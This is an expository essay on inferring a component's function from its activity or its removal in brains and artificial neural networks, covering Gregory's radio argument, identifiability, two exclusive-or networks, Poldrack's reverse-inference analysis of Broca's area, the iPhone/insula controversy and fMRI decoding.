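# Inferring what a part does from its activity or its removal, in brains and in neural networks

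## What it means to infer a part's function

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks both try to work out what each part of a complicated system contributes to what the whole system does. A part may be a region of the brain, a single nerve cell or a unit inside a language model. Both fields rely mainly on two methods. Researchers record which parts become active while the system performs a task, and they damage or remove a part to see what the system can no longer do. From either kind of evidence, they often conclude that the part computes something in particular, for instance that a patch of cortex recognises faces, but the evidence is usually not enough to establish this.

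The British psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to explain why the effect of removing a part may not reveal the part's function. If a working radio howls after a component is removed, it does not follow that the component was a howl suppressor. It might have been a capacitor that held the supply voltage steady. Without it, signals from the late stages of the amplifier leak through the shared supply into the early stages, and the remaining circuit howls because it amplifies its own output. In an interview for the online archive Web of Stories, Gregory called what remains "a modified total system", in which every surviving component works in a new internal environment. He was criticizing neurologists who, when a patient lost some tissue and developed a symptom, inferred that the tissue had been holding the symptom back.

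Gregory first made the argument at the 1958 symposium on the Mechanisation of Thought Processes at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which he later described as a very early meeting on what became artificial intelligence. He returned to it in "The brain as an engineering problem" (1961) and *The Logic of the Localization of Function in the Central Nervous System* (1962). The 1962 chapter opens with removal experiments that work. Children shut their eyes or block their ears and learn which organ they need for seeing and which for hearing. The heart's function is harder to work out, and Aristotle thought the brain's function was to cool the blood. Eyes are probably an easy case because they sit at the edge of the system, so closing them leaves the rest running much as before. Even so, the child learns only that seeing depends on the eyes, not what the retina does with light.

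### Two inferences

Written out as schemas, the two ways of reasoning look like this:

In an activity inference, a researcher observes that part P is active during task T and concludes that P computes F. In a removal inference, the researcher observes that task T fails without P and concludes that P computes F.

T is something the whole system does, such as recognising a face or finishing a sentence. F is an operation on signals, such as comparing two of them or storing one for later. In both schemas, F appears in the conclusion but not in the premise. The researcher adds F because of a theory that T requires it, and assigns it to P because P is active during T or because removing P impairs T. But any interesting task requires many operations, and P might carry out any of them.

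Each inference therefore depends on an assumption that the schema leaves out. The activity inference assumes that P is active only when F is under way. This can be more or less true, and Bayes' rule gives a way to quantify it. The removal inference assumes that the other parts keep working as before, and the radio is a counterexample. Gregory thought brain imaging had the same problem, because a scan shows more activity in one place but not how that activity relates to what is happening in the whole brain.

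This reflects a general point in the philosophy of science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not which member. If a researcher who thinks P computes F removes P, and the system can still do the task, the result alone doesn't show whether P never computed F, P did compute F but another part took over, or the task did not need F.

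### Three things that "function" can mean

Some of the trouble comes from the word "function", which people use for claims of different strength. They may mean that a part is active during a task, that the task needs the part, or that the part performs a particular operation on the signals that reach it. A radio's power lead is active whenever the radio receives a station, and the radio can't receive any station without it, but the lead only conducts current.

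Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, distinguish "behavioural function", which covers psychological labels such as episodic memory or speech production, from "operation-function", the computation a region performs that contributes to the behaviour. Their main example is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. They found that researchers have credited it with more than twenty functions, including autobiographical memory, novelty detection, binding, pattern separation, spatial navigation, imagining scenes and creative thinking. Some of these are tasks and some are operations. Genon and colleagues compare the list to the faces of a polyhedron whose core nobody observes directly. They suspect that one core operation lies behind most of the labels, though the length of the list does not establish this.

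Removal and activity provide evidence about different senses of "function". Surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe, including most of the hippocampus, from a patient known as H.M., who afterwards had great difficulty forming new memories. This is good evidence that forming new memories requires the removed tissue. It does not show whether that tissue binds the elements of an experience together, keeps similar experiences apart or stabilises them over time, since losing any of these abilities could cause amnesia. Imaging supports even weaker conclusions. Genon and colleagues point out that a region may become more active because the task demands more attention than the control condition, in which case its activity is a by-product of the experimental design.

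Pooling many imaging studies helps to identify a part's function but does not settle it. Genon and colleagues looked at which tasks activate one part of the left premotor cortex, an area in the frontal lobe usually associated with planning movement. These included explicit memory, imagining scenes, and deception. They proposed that these tasks all involve abstraction from the here and now, then speculated that this abstraction might itself reflect the processing of sequences for prediction. The list of tasks fits both proposals.

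The word "function" is clearer if it refers only to the operation a part performs. If altering a part changes a behaviour, the part is causally relevant to that behaviour, but a researcher can show this without knowing what the part computes.

### When evidence leaves the answer open

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits several combinations, such as one orange with eight apples or four oranges with two apples. The entry distinguishes transient underdetermination, which arises because the evidence so far is thin, from permanent underdetermination, which no possible evidence could resolve.

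Most cases in brains and networks fall between those extremes. In the shopping example, rereading the total would not help, but a different measurement would. Someone who counted seven pieces of fruit would know that there were three oranges and four apples.

Statisticians and modellers have an exact vocabulary for this. A question is identifiable if the permitted data would fix its answer uniquely. *Think before you fit* (2025), a paper on models in systems biology, puts the test for a model with parameters θ as follows: could anyone determine θ given infinite, noise-free data? The answer is no if some other set of parameters θ* produces the same output at every moment,

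f(t, θ) = f(t, θ*) for all t.

If a drug's concentration x falls at the rate pqx, where p and q are unknown constants, then x(t) = x(0)e^(−pqt). The curve depends only on the product pq, so p = 2 and q = 3 give the same curve as p = 1 and q = 6. Taking more blood samples can make the estimate of pq more precise, but it can't determine p or q separately.

Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, distinguishes this structural failure from a practical one. Practical non-identifiability arises because real data are finite and noisy, and better or more data can fix it. Structural non-identifiability comes from the equations and the choice of what to measure, so no amount of further data on the same variables can remove it. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), a review of the field,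 describes as doomed to fail any attempt to fix the structural kind by sampling more densely or for longer, and recommends measuring additional variables. In the drug example, a separate experiment that measured p would resolve the problem.

Data may narrow a parameter to a few values without settling which is right. If only the square of p affects the output, for example, p could be either 3 or −3. Data can also determine a combination of parameters without determining each one, as the blood samples determine pq. Similarly, the behaviour of a brain or network may establish what the whole system computes without showing what each part does.

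Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extended the idea from parameters to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations as incompatible when both aim to explain the same behaviour and use the same strategy for simplifying it, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two different wiring diagrams of the same radio therefore compete, but an account of its stages does not compete with an account of its electrons, because the two differ in aim or strategy.

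### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neural network is made of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activity. Units are arranged in layers, each of which takes its input from earlier layers, and the units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are good enough. Nobody chooses what an individual hidden unit will do, so its function has to be inferred.

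Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers also contain attention heads. A language model processes text as a sequence of words and word fragments. For each position in the sequence, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then moves a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one.

The activities of a thousand units at one moment are a thousand numbers, which together specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space called the activation space. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one property, such as the text being in French. They look for directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions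 from a large set.

Researchers can test whether a property is present in the activity by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activity. They can also intervene by ablating a part, which means deleting it or replacing its activity with zero or an average value. In brains, this is usually called a lesion. Activation patching is a more delicate intervention. Researchers run the network on one input and save a part's activity. They then run the network on a second input, replace the part's activity with the saved activity, and observe how the output changes.

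A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. Méloux and colleagues define it formally as a piece of the network that contains at least one path from input to output. On their account, a complete explanation needs both a circuit, to show where the computation happens, and a mapping from the circuit's activities to the values of an algorithm's variables, to show what is computed.

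### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

A network with two hidden units that computes exclusive-or is small enough to show all of this. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each hidden unit has activity 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A network can compute "A or B, but not both" by subtraction or by addition. In the difference network, one hidden unit is active when A + B exceeds 0.5, which computes "A or B", and another is active when A + B exceeds 1.5, which computes "A and B". The output is the first unit's activity minus the second's. In the sum network, one hidden unit is active when A − B exceeds 0.5, which computes "A and not B", and another is active when B − A exceeds 0.5, which computes "B and not A". The output is the sum of their activities.

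| A | B | A or B | A and B | Output of difference network | A and not B | B and not A | Output of sum network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns agree in every row, and the rows cover every possible input. An experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs therefore can't tell which network is which, however many times they run them. Yet the explanations are incompatible, because only the difference network contains a part that detects when both inputs are on. This is a small example of structural non-identifiability when behaviour is the only thing measured.

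Other measurements can distinguish the two networks. When both inputs are 1, both hidden units are active in the difference network and silent in the sum network. A probe for "both inputs are on" therefore succeeds on the difference network's hidden layer. It must fail on the sum network's hidden layer, which is in the same state whether both inputs are on or both are off. The outputs also differ for some inputs other than 0 and 1, if the experimenter may use them. When A and B are both 0.4, the difference network returns 1 and the sum network returns 0.

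Recording a part's activity can also leave its function ambiguous. Suppose the experimenter records one hidden unit only while B is 0. The unit is silent when A is 0 and active when A is 1. "A" is a natural label for it, but "A or B", "A and not B" and "exclusive-or" fit equally well, since the four differ only when B is 1. In this case, more data of the same kind can resolve the ambiguity. Two further recordings with B at 1, one for each value of A, would rule out all but one of the four labels.

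That cure is practical only because the network is tiny. With n inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are 2^n possible input patterns, and after recordings on k of them, 2^(2^n − k) different rules still fit. For ten inputs there are 1,024 patterns, and recording 1,000 of them still leaves 2^24 rules, about 16.8 million. Most are so contrived that nobody would propose them, but the experimenter has to exclude them by preferring simple rules, because they all fit the recordings.

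The example also shows that both the activity inference and the removal inference can fail. Each of the four hidden units is active at some point while its network computes exclusive-or, and removing any one of them makes its network fail at exclusive-or. Both inferences therefore lead to the false conclusion that each unit computes exclusive-or.

Ablating the "A or B" unit in the difference network makes it return 0 for the first three inputs and −1 when both inputs are on, a value that neither intact network ever produces. The −1 appears because the "A and B" unit still subtracts 1, but the "A or B" unit no longer supplies the 1 it was subtracted from. Someone reasoning like Gregory's neurologists would wrongly conclude that the missing unit's function was to suppress negative numbers.

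Ablation is much more informative when the experimenter records which inputs cause errors and what those errors are, not only whether the task fails. Without its "A and B" unit, the difference network fails only when both inputs are on. Without its "A and not B" unit, the sum network fails only when A is on and B is off. These patterns distinguish the two designs, but the comparison is easy because both designs are already known. Other designs also compute exclusive-or, such as one whose output requires both an "A or B" unit and a "not both" unit to be active. In a trained network, the experimenter has no list of candidate designs to start from, and when Méloux and colleagues searched small trained networks exhaustively, they found many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests.

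## Inferring a mental process from an active region

Much of the evidence about which parts of the human brain are active during a task comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes follow the activity of nearby nerve cells. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during the task with its signal during a control condition, and they call a region active if its signal is reliably higher during the task.

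These experiments start from a task and find the regions that respond to it. Many researchers then reason in the opposite direction, from an active region to the mental process behind the activity. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. The American neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), broke it into three steps:

1. In the present study, region Z was active during task A.
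2. In earlier studies, region Z was active during process X, or so the researchers believed.
3. Therefore process X is under way during task A.

Poldrack called this reasoning an epidemic and admitted that his own papers contained it. In one of his examples, people in a scanner could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that responds to rewards, and the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found that the striatum of rats was more active while they suckled their pups than while they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

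In reverse inference, researchers observe that a new task activates a region whose function earlier studies have supposedly established, and conclude that the task involves the corresponding mental process. Like the activity inference, this assumes that the region is active only when the process is under way.

### Affirming the consequent

In its simplest form, the argument is that region Z is active whenever process X occurs, and region Z is active now, so process X must be occurring. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something other than process X can also activate region Z. Similarly, a car with a flat battery won't start, but a car that won't start may just be out of fuel.

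Poldrack pointed out that the argument would be valid if Z were active when and only when X was under way. The "only when" half makes activity in Z conclusive evidence of X, because it excludes every other cause. The "when" half implies that X is absent if Z is inactive. Few regions come close to meeting the "only when" condition, since most contribute to several processes.

The premises of an invalid argument can still be evidence for its conclusion. When a car fails to start, a flat battery becomes more likely, and how much more likely depends on how often cars fail to start for other reasons. Similarly, activity in a brain region can be evidence of a mental process, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the region is active without that process.

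### From a fallacy to a probability

Let A stand for activity in the region and X for the process being under way. Four quantities matter:

- The hit rate, P(A | X), is the probability that the region is active when the process is under way.
- The false-alarm rate, P(A | not X), is the probability that the region is active when the process is not under way.
- The prior, P(X), is the probability that the task involves the process, as judged before anyone looks at the scan.
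- The posterior, P(X | A), is the same probability after the scan has shown activity.

The probability that X and A occur together equals P(A | X)P(X), and it also equals P(X | A)P(A). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(X | A) = P(A | X)P(X) / P(A)

The region can be active with or without the process, so P(A) = P(A | X)P(X) + P(A | not X)P(not X). Writing the rule once for X and once for not X, then dividing one by the other, removes P(A) altogether:

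P(X | A) / P(not X | A) = [P(A | X) / P(A | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

The left side gives the odds of the process after the scan, and the last bracket gives the odds before it. The middle bracket is the Bayes factor, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how selective the region is for the process.

If the false-alarm rate is zero, activity makes the process certain, which is the "only if" case again. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, the Bayes factor is 1 and the scan does not change the odds. A high hit rate alone is therefore not evidence for the process. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, quoted in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022), gives the example of a prefrontal region that is active in 80% of difficult working-memory tasks. If recognition memory, emotion and pain also activate it about 80% of the time,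 its activity gives no reason to infer working memory rather than one of the others.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack applied the formula to one of the oldest claims in the field, that activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, implies language processing. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers in September 2005. He placed a cube 20 mm wide around a point that an earlier study had found active when people attended to the sounds or meanings of words, and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

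| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The hit rate is 166/869, or 19.1%, and the false-alarm rate is 199/2,353, or 8.5%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, about 2.3. Someone who gave a task a 0.5 probability of involving language should raise it to 0.69 after seeing activity in the cube. By a convention that Poldrack takes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

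A prior of 50% is generous because, as Poldrack noted, researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate, and for these the prior is low. With a prior of 10%, activity in the cube raises the probability of language only to 20%. Even within BrainMap, where 27% of the comparisons concerned language, most of the comparisons that activated the cube (199 of 365) did not concern language. The same table shows that inactivity in the cube is only weak evidence against language. It lowers a prior of 50% only to 47%, because four out of five language comparisons did not activate the cube.

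An experimenter can use other evidence to raise the prior probability that a task engages a mental process, but cannot change a region's selectivity. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people while they considered moral dilemmas, and inferred from the active regions that "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, engaged emotion more than impersonal ones. They also found that people took longer to call an action appropriate than inappropriate in personal dilemmas, and the reverse in impersonal ones. Poldrack thought these response times strengthened the inference, provided that slow answers reflect emotional conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) contends that the imaging data remain a very weak test of Greene's theory because the regions involved serve many purposes.

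### What makes selectivity hard to estimate

Poldrack's Bayes factor has little sampling error. If we treat the comparisons as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 2.7. A larger database would narrow that interval, but the main problems are with what the counts represent.

One problem is that the false-alarm rate is an average over whatever else scientists happened to study. Suppose a region is active in 30% of memory studies and 5% of studies on every other topic except language. If memory accounts for 16% of the non-language literature, the false-alarm rate is 9%. If memory accounts for half, the rate is 17.5%. With a hit rate of 19%, the Bayes factor for language falls from 2.1 to 1.1, although nothing about the brain has changed.

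The literature covers some topics much more than others. NeuroSynth is an online database that automatically extracts coordinates of activity and frequent terms from published papers. According to figures that Calzavarini and Cevolani take from its creator, Yarkoni, 16% of its studies mention memory and 3.5% mention pain. By default, NeuroSynth sets every term's prior probability to 0.5 so that common terms have no advantage over rare ones. This replaces a questionable prior with an arbitrary one, and it doesn't change the false-alarm rate, which is still averaged over the uneven literature.

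The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the region. Poldrack repeated his search with cubes of different widths around the same point and found Bayes factors of 4.5 at 4 mm, 2.4 at 12 mm, 2.3 at 20 mm and 1.7 at 40 mm. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube. A claim about "Broca's area" as a whole therefore probably rests on weaker evidence than his main calculation suggests.

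The labels are the hardest problem to fix. BrainMap's "language" category covered spelling, speech sounds, meaning, speech and syntax, so a Bayes factor of 2.3 applies to the whole group and may be badly wrong for any one of them. A study's label also usually describes its task. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. They objected that the phrase presents a theory as a description, because it assumes the task isolates working memory. Making people remember more items also changes their motivation and attention, and upsets some who can't do it. Even taking longer over a task can raise the fMRI signal, because the signal adds up over time.

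NeuroSynth's labels are cruder still, since they are words that appear often in a paper. Adding more papers with the same kinds of label can't separate a process from the tasks researchers use to study it, so this part of the problem is one of structural identifiability.

### The insula and the iPhone

On 1 October 2011, the *New York Times* published an opinion piece by the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom, titled "You Love Your iPhone. Literally." A neuromarketing firm had scanned eight men and eight women while they heard or watched an iPhone ring and vibrate. Lindstrom reported a burst of activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Because the insula was linked to love and compassion, he concluded that the subjects loved their phones and were not addicted to them.

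Forty-five neuroscientists signed a letter of protest. In the full version, which Poldrack posted as *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011), they objected that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in research on decisions it is more often linked to negative emotions than positive ones. Poldrack's slides for the talk *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* give a lower figure, with some voxels active in up to 20% of studies.

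Either figure limits what the scan could show. Dividing Bayes' rule by the prior gives P(X | A)/P(X) = P(A | X)/P(A). The hit rate, P(A | X), can't exceed 1, so activity can multiply the probability of a process by at most 1/P(A). If the insula is active a third of the time, its activity can at most triple the probability of love. If it is active a fifth of the time, its activity can multiply that probability by at most five. A reader who had given the phone a 5% chance of arousing love could therefore go no higher than 15% or 25%, and could reach those limits only if love always activates the insula. It may not, since Poldrack, whom Yarkoni quotes in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, pointed out that the best-known imaging studies of love had found activity in reward areas instead.

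Yarkoni also offered a more ordinary explanation. A sudden sight or sound attracts attention, and attending to something salient reliably activates the insula, so he would have expected almost any picture or sound to produce the same result.

In comments on Poldrack's blog, which Poldrack preserved in *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times* (2011), Lindstrom wrote that the firm had used standardised methods and that its results were completely reproducible. Reproducible results would support the claim that the insula had been active, but the critics doubted what the activity meant. Another commenter, Jared Van Snellenberg, replied with a parody. Pictures of a person's mother activate the fusiform gyrus, which responds to faces, and so do pictures of Barack Obama, but that doesn't mean people think Obama is their mother.

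The same newspaper had printed a similar piece four years earlier about voters' reactions to presidential candidates. According to Poldrack's slides, its writers took activity in the insula as a sign of disgust at John Edwards.

### The best available explanation

Defenders of reverse inference reply that almost no scientific reasoning is deductively valid. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor who infers a throat infection from fever and white spots on the tonsils affirms the consequent, but is often right. Poldrack had mentioned abduction in 2006, and in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013) he complained that reviewers had started using the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which he said he would never use himself. Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024), in *Inference to the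 best neuroscientific explanation*, go further and treat reverse inference as inference to the best explanation. They argue that we have to decide case by case whether an inference is warranted.

Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a weak use of reverse inference, which suggests hypotheses worth testing, from a strong use, which gives a reason to accept one. The weak use is easy to defend. Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues used NeuroSynth to find which terms are associated with activity in each part of the striatum. They linked working memory and arithmetic to its posterior caudate, although most researchers had attributed such abilities to the cortex. A later experiment can test that link, and little is lost if it is wrong.

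The strong use is riskier. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used the NeuroSynth database to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the brain's inner surface, is selective for pain. They compared pain with executive processes, conflict and salience, and pain ranked highest. Yarkoni objected that an explanation can beat three rivals and still be a poor one. In a further analysis, pain also ranked above each of the other terms in the database, which partly answers that objection. Yarkoni's more serious objection was that Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the terms by z-scores when they should have compared posterior probabilities. A z-score measures how confidently the data exclude a zero association, so a weak association can have a high z-score if there is enough data.

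Even with better statistics, which hypothesis is "best" depends on the measure used. Suppose that observing activity in a region lowers the probability of attention from 90% to 82% and raises the probability of pain from 5% to 20%. Attention still has the higher posterior probability, but pain has the higher Bayes factor, at about 4.8 against 0.5. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that neuroscientists use both measures without discussing how they relate. They think Yarkoni was too pessimistic about strong reverse inference, but their own analysis leaves it without an agreed rule for choosing the best hypothesis.

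### Named rivals and known tasks

The philosopher Edouard Machery avoids some of these difficulties by asking for less. In his version, the researcher names two hypotheses, X and Y, and compares how probable each makes the activity:

P(A | X) / P(A | Y)

If a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve pain and 10% of tasks that involve surprise, its activity favours pain over surprise by six to one. The researcher can calculate this ratio without a prior or the false-alarm rate over all other processes, so the uneven mix of studies in the literature matters much less. A region with many functions can still provide good evidence if only one of them is a serious candidate in the experiment.

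However, this result only compares two hypotheses. It doesn't show that pain is probable, since both may have been unlikely from the start, and a third process may explain the activity better than either. The test must also compare the hypothesis with the right alternative. If Yarkoni is right that almost any salient sight or sound activates the insula, then P(A | attention) is close to 1, and insula activity could favour love over attention by a trivial amount at most.

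Florian Hutzler instead restricts the inference to a known task, which makes every probability in Bayes' rule conditional on that task. Suppose a region responds to spelling, pain and music. If its hit rate for spelling is 60% and its false-alarm rate across all tasks is 30%, the Bayes factor is 2. In a silent reading task without pain or music, the false-alarm rate might fall to 5%, which would raise the Bayes factor to 12. Poldrack and Anthony Wagner had made a related argument in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004). They reviewed evidence that processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings activate different parts of the left prefrontal cortex. Someone who already knows that a task involves words can use that difference to judge which kind of processing is happening.

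Poldrack accepted Hutzler's analysis but not its relevance to most published work. He argued that researchers seldom have data from very similar tasks, and that they usually turn to reverse inference when they can't explain activity in an unexpected region. This seems right. Hutzler's method needs earlier experiments on the same task in which the process was known, by other means, to be sometimes present and sometimes absent, and nobody had such data for ringing phones.

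### Decoding patterns of activity

Most regions respond to many processes, but a pattern across thousands of voxels may be far more distinctive. In a typical decoding study, people perform two or more tasks in the scanner, and the researcher labels each recorded pattern with its task. A classifier learns to predict the label by giving each voxel a weight. The researcher then tests the classifier on new data, often from a different person.

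Decoding mental processes from patterns of brain activity can work very well. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes a study by Tor Wager and colleagues in which a classifier correctly identified painful heat 93% of the time and mistook non-painful heat for painful heat 7% of the time. This gives a Bayes factor of about 13, compared with 2.3 for inferring language processing from activity in Broca's area. The philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argue that decoding doesn't require any assumptions about what individual regions do, because the link between pattern and process comes from the same experiment.

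However, the Bayes factor of 13 compares pain with harmless warmth, so it gives little indication of how well the pattern would distinguish pain from grief or nausea. The 2017 paper *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* notes that the most accurate classifiers cover a narrow set of conditions. It found little evidence that they would generalise to new laboratories, experimental designs and groups of people.

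Weiskopf's objection would remain even if they did. He distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable sign that a process is under way, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the active region carry out the process. If one region performs a computation and always excites a second, activity in either predicts the computation equally well, although only the first region performs it. A blood test for a biomarker can likewise reveal a disease without measuring its cause.

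A classifier may also give large weights to regions that contain no information about the task. Suppose one region's signal is s + n, where s depends on the stimulus and n is noise, perhaps from head movement. A second region picks up half of the noise and nothing else, so its signal is n/2. Subtracting twice the second signal from the first leaves exactly s. The best classifier therefore gives the second region twice the weight of the first, although the second region's activity alone reveals nothing about the stimulus. Weiskopf cites a case like this from Stefan Haufe and colleagues. Critics reply that the problem arises only when the noise is large compared with the signal, but Weiskopf answers that researchers often don't know whether it is.

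The weights can also be unstable. In one study that Weiskopf reviews, changing a classifier's settings raised the reproducibility of its weight map, measured as a correlation, from 0 to 0.5 but reduced its accuracy from about 72% to 50%. The most accurate version would have given high weights to different voxels each time the researchers retrained it.

Decoding also doesn't remove the problem of regions with several functions. André Knops and colleagues trained a classifier on activity in part of the parietal lobe while people moved their eyes left or right, and it predicted the direction correctly about 70% of the time. They then applied it, unchanged, to scans of the same people doing arithmetic, treating addition as rightward and subtraction as leftward. It classified 61% of additions and 49% of subtractions correctly. Even if the modest overall success is real, it could mean that the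 region shifts attention along a mental number line or that it does something more abstract that both tasks need.

A classifier predicts a label that the experimenter supplied, so its success doesn't establish what the units it reads from compute. In both exclusive-or networks, a decoder can read "exactly one input is on" perfectly from the hidden units, by subtracting their activities in the difference network and adding them in the sum network. Yet the hidden units of the two networks compute different things. Failure to decode is just as hard to interpret. Electrodes in macaque visual cortex can recover the identity of a face where fMRI decoding can't, probably because neurons with similar responses are not grouped closely enough for a voxel to reflect them.

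### Larger databases and better measurements

Databases have grown much larger since Poldrack counted comparisons from 749 papers. NeuroSynth held 14,371 studies and 1,334 searchable terms in early 2024, according to *Population-Level Age Effects on the White Matter Structure Subserving Cognitive Flexibility*. *Neurosynth Compose* (2026) puts the whole literature at more than 60,000 studies and introduces a web platform where researchers can build meta-analyses from studies they have chosen and checked themselves. Careful selection could reduce the problems with labels and with the mix of studies, but it takes a lot of expert time, and the platform alone does not provide better estimates of selectivity.

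Everyday practice has changed less. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non-Dilemma Contexts*, a meta-analysis, responds to the problem of reverse inference by correlating its brain maps with NeuroSynth's maps for individual terms. "Theory mind", which refers to the ability to reason about other people's thoughts, was among the four terms chosen for regions more active in dilemmas and also among the four chosen for regions more active without them. The term therefore can't explain the difference between the two contexts.

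Decoding is getting better at identifying what a person sees or hears. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) matches fMRI activity to the numerical codes that large AI models assign to images, text and sounds. Simple linear decoders trained to pair each scan with the right code beat both a standard regression method and more complex non-linear decoders. These decoders can help find the stimulus that produced a scan, but they don't show what any region does with that stimulus.

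The clearest progress on selectivity has come from measuring it directly rather than relying on a mixed literature. The position of a region varies between people, so a cube at fixed coordinates may cover a face-selective patch in one person and miss it in another. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025) presents a 14-minute scan that finds such regions in each individual, including ones that respond selectively to faces, scenes, bodies, words and language. The regions remained selective in data not used to find them, and their selectivity was as strong as with the established scans. This is much better evidence than a count of published coordinates, but it shows only that a region is selective relative to the other conditions tested.

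*Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes, and cognitive control* (2026) applied a similar approach to the insula, comparing activity in those four domains with a sample of 135 for each. Most imaging analyses can show that a region is active but can't distinguish real inactivity from a lack of data. This one calculated a Bayes factor for every voxel in each domain. The Bayes factor compared activity with no activity, whereas Poldrack's comparison was between processes. A voxel counted as selective for pain only if the data favoured activity during pain by more than 4.32 to 1 and favoured no activity in each of the other three domains.

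The researchers mapped selective zones and zones that all four domains activated. Activity in a pain-selective part of the insula can therefore favour pain over the other three domains, while activity in a shared zone does little to distinguish among the four. Love was not one of the domains. The researchers also caution against treating a selective voxel as a group of identically tuned neurons, because one voxel probably contains several populations of neurons that respond to different things.

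## Parts with several functions and functions with several parts

Most brain regions respond to several kinds of task. In 2000, Laurent Cohen and colleagues concluded that a patch of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, identifies the visual forms of words, because it responded more to words than to checkerboards. The philosopher Klein points out in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* that the same patch also responds when people name pictures or colours, or read braille. Some people can still read after a stroke destroys much of this area, so other parts of the brain must also be able to support reading.

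Parts and functions can fail to correspond one-to-one in two ways. One part may serve several functions, which neuroscientists call pluripotentiality or multifunctionality. Several structurally different parts may also each be able to produce the same behaviour, which they call degeneracy.

Pluripotentiality, where one region has several functions, makes the region's activity weaker evidence for any one process, because the region is more often active without that process. Klein adds that it undermines the region's original label. If the fusiform patch responds to colours and braille, comparing its responses to words and checkerboards never justified calling it a word area.

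Removing a part may cause no deficit even if the part is normally involved in a function, because another part may be able to perform that function instead. This degeneracy also makes an inactive region poor evidence that a process is absent.

### How one part comes to serve several functions

The neural reuse hypothesis attributes pluripotentiality to the brain acquiring new abilities by putting existing circuits to additional uses. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021) compare several versions of this hypothesis in *From Action to Cognition*. One version, neuronal recycling, concerns skills such as reading, which are too recent for evolution to have produced a dedicated region. Learning to read must therefore take over cortex that already performs suitable computations. In people who can't read, faces activate the left and right inferior temporal cortex about equally, but in readers the response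 is stronger on the right. Tests of people with different degrees of literacy suggest that reading gradually takes over face-sensitive areas on the left.

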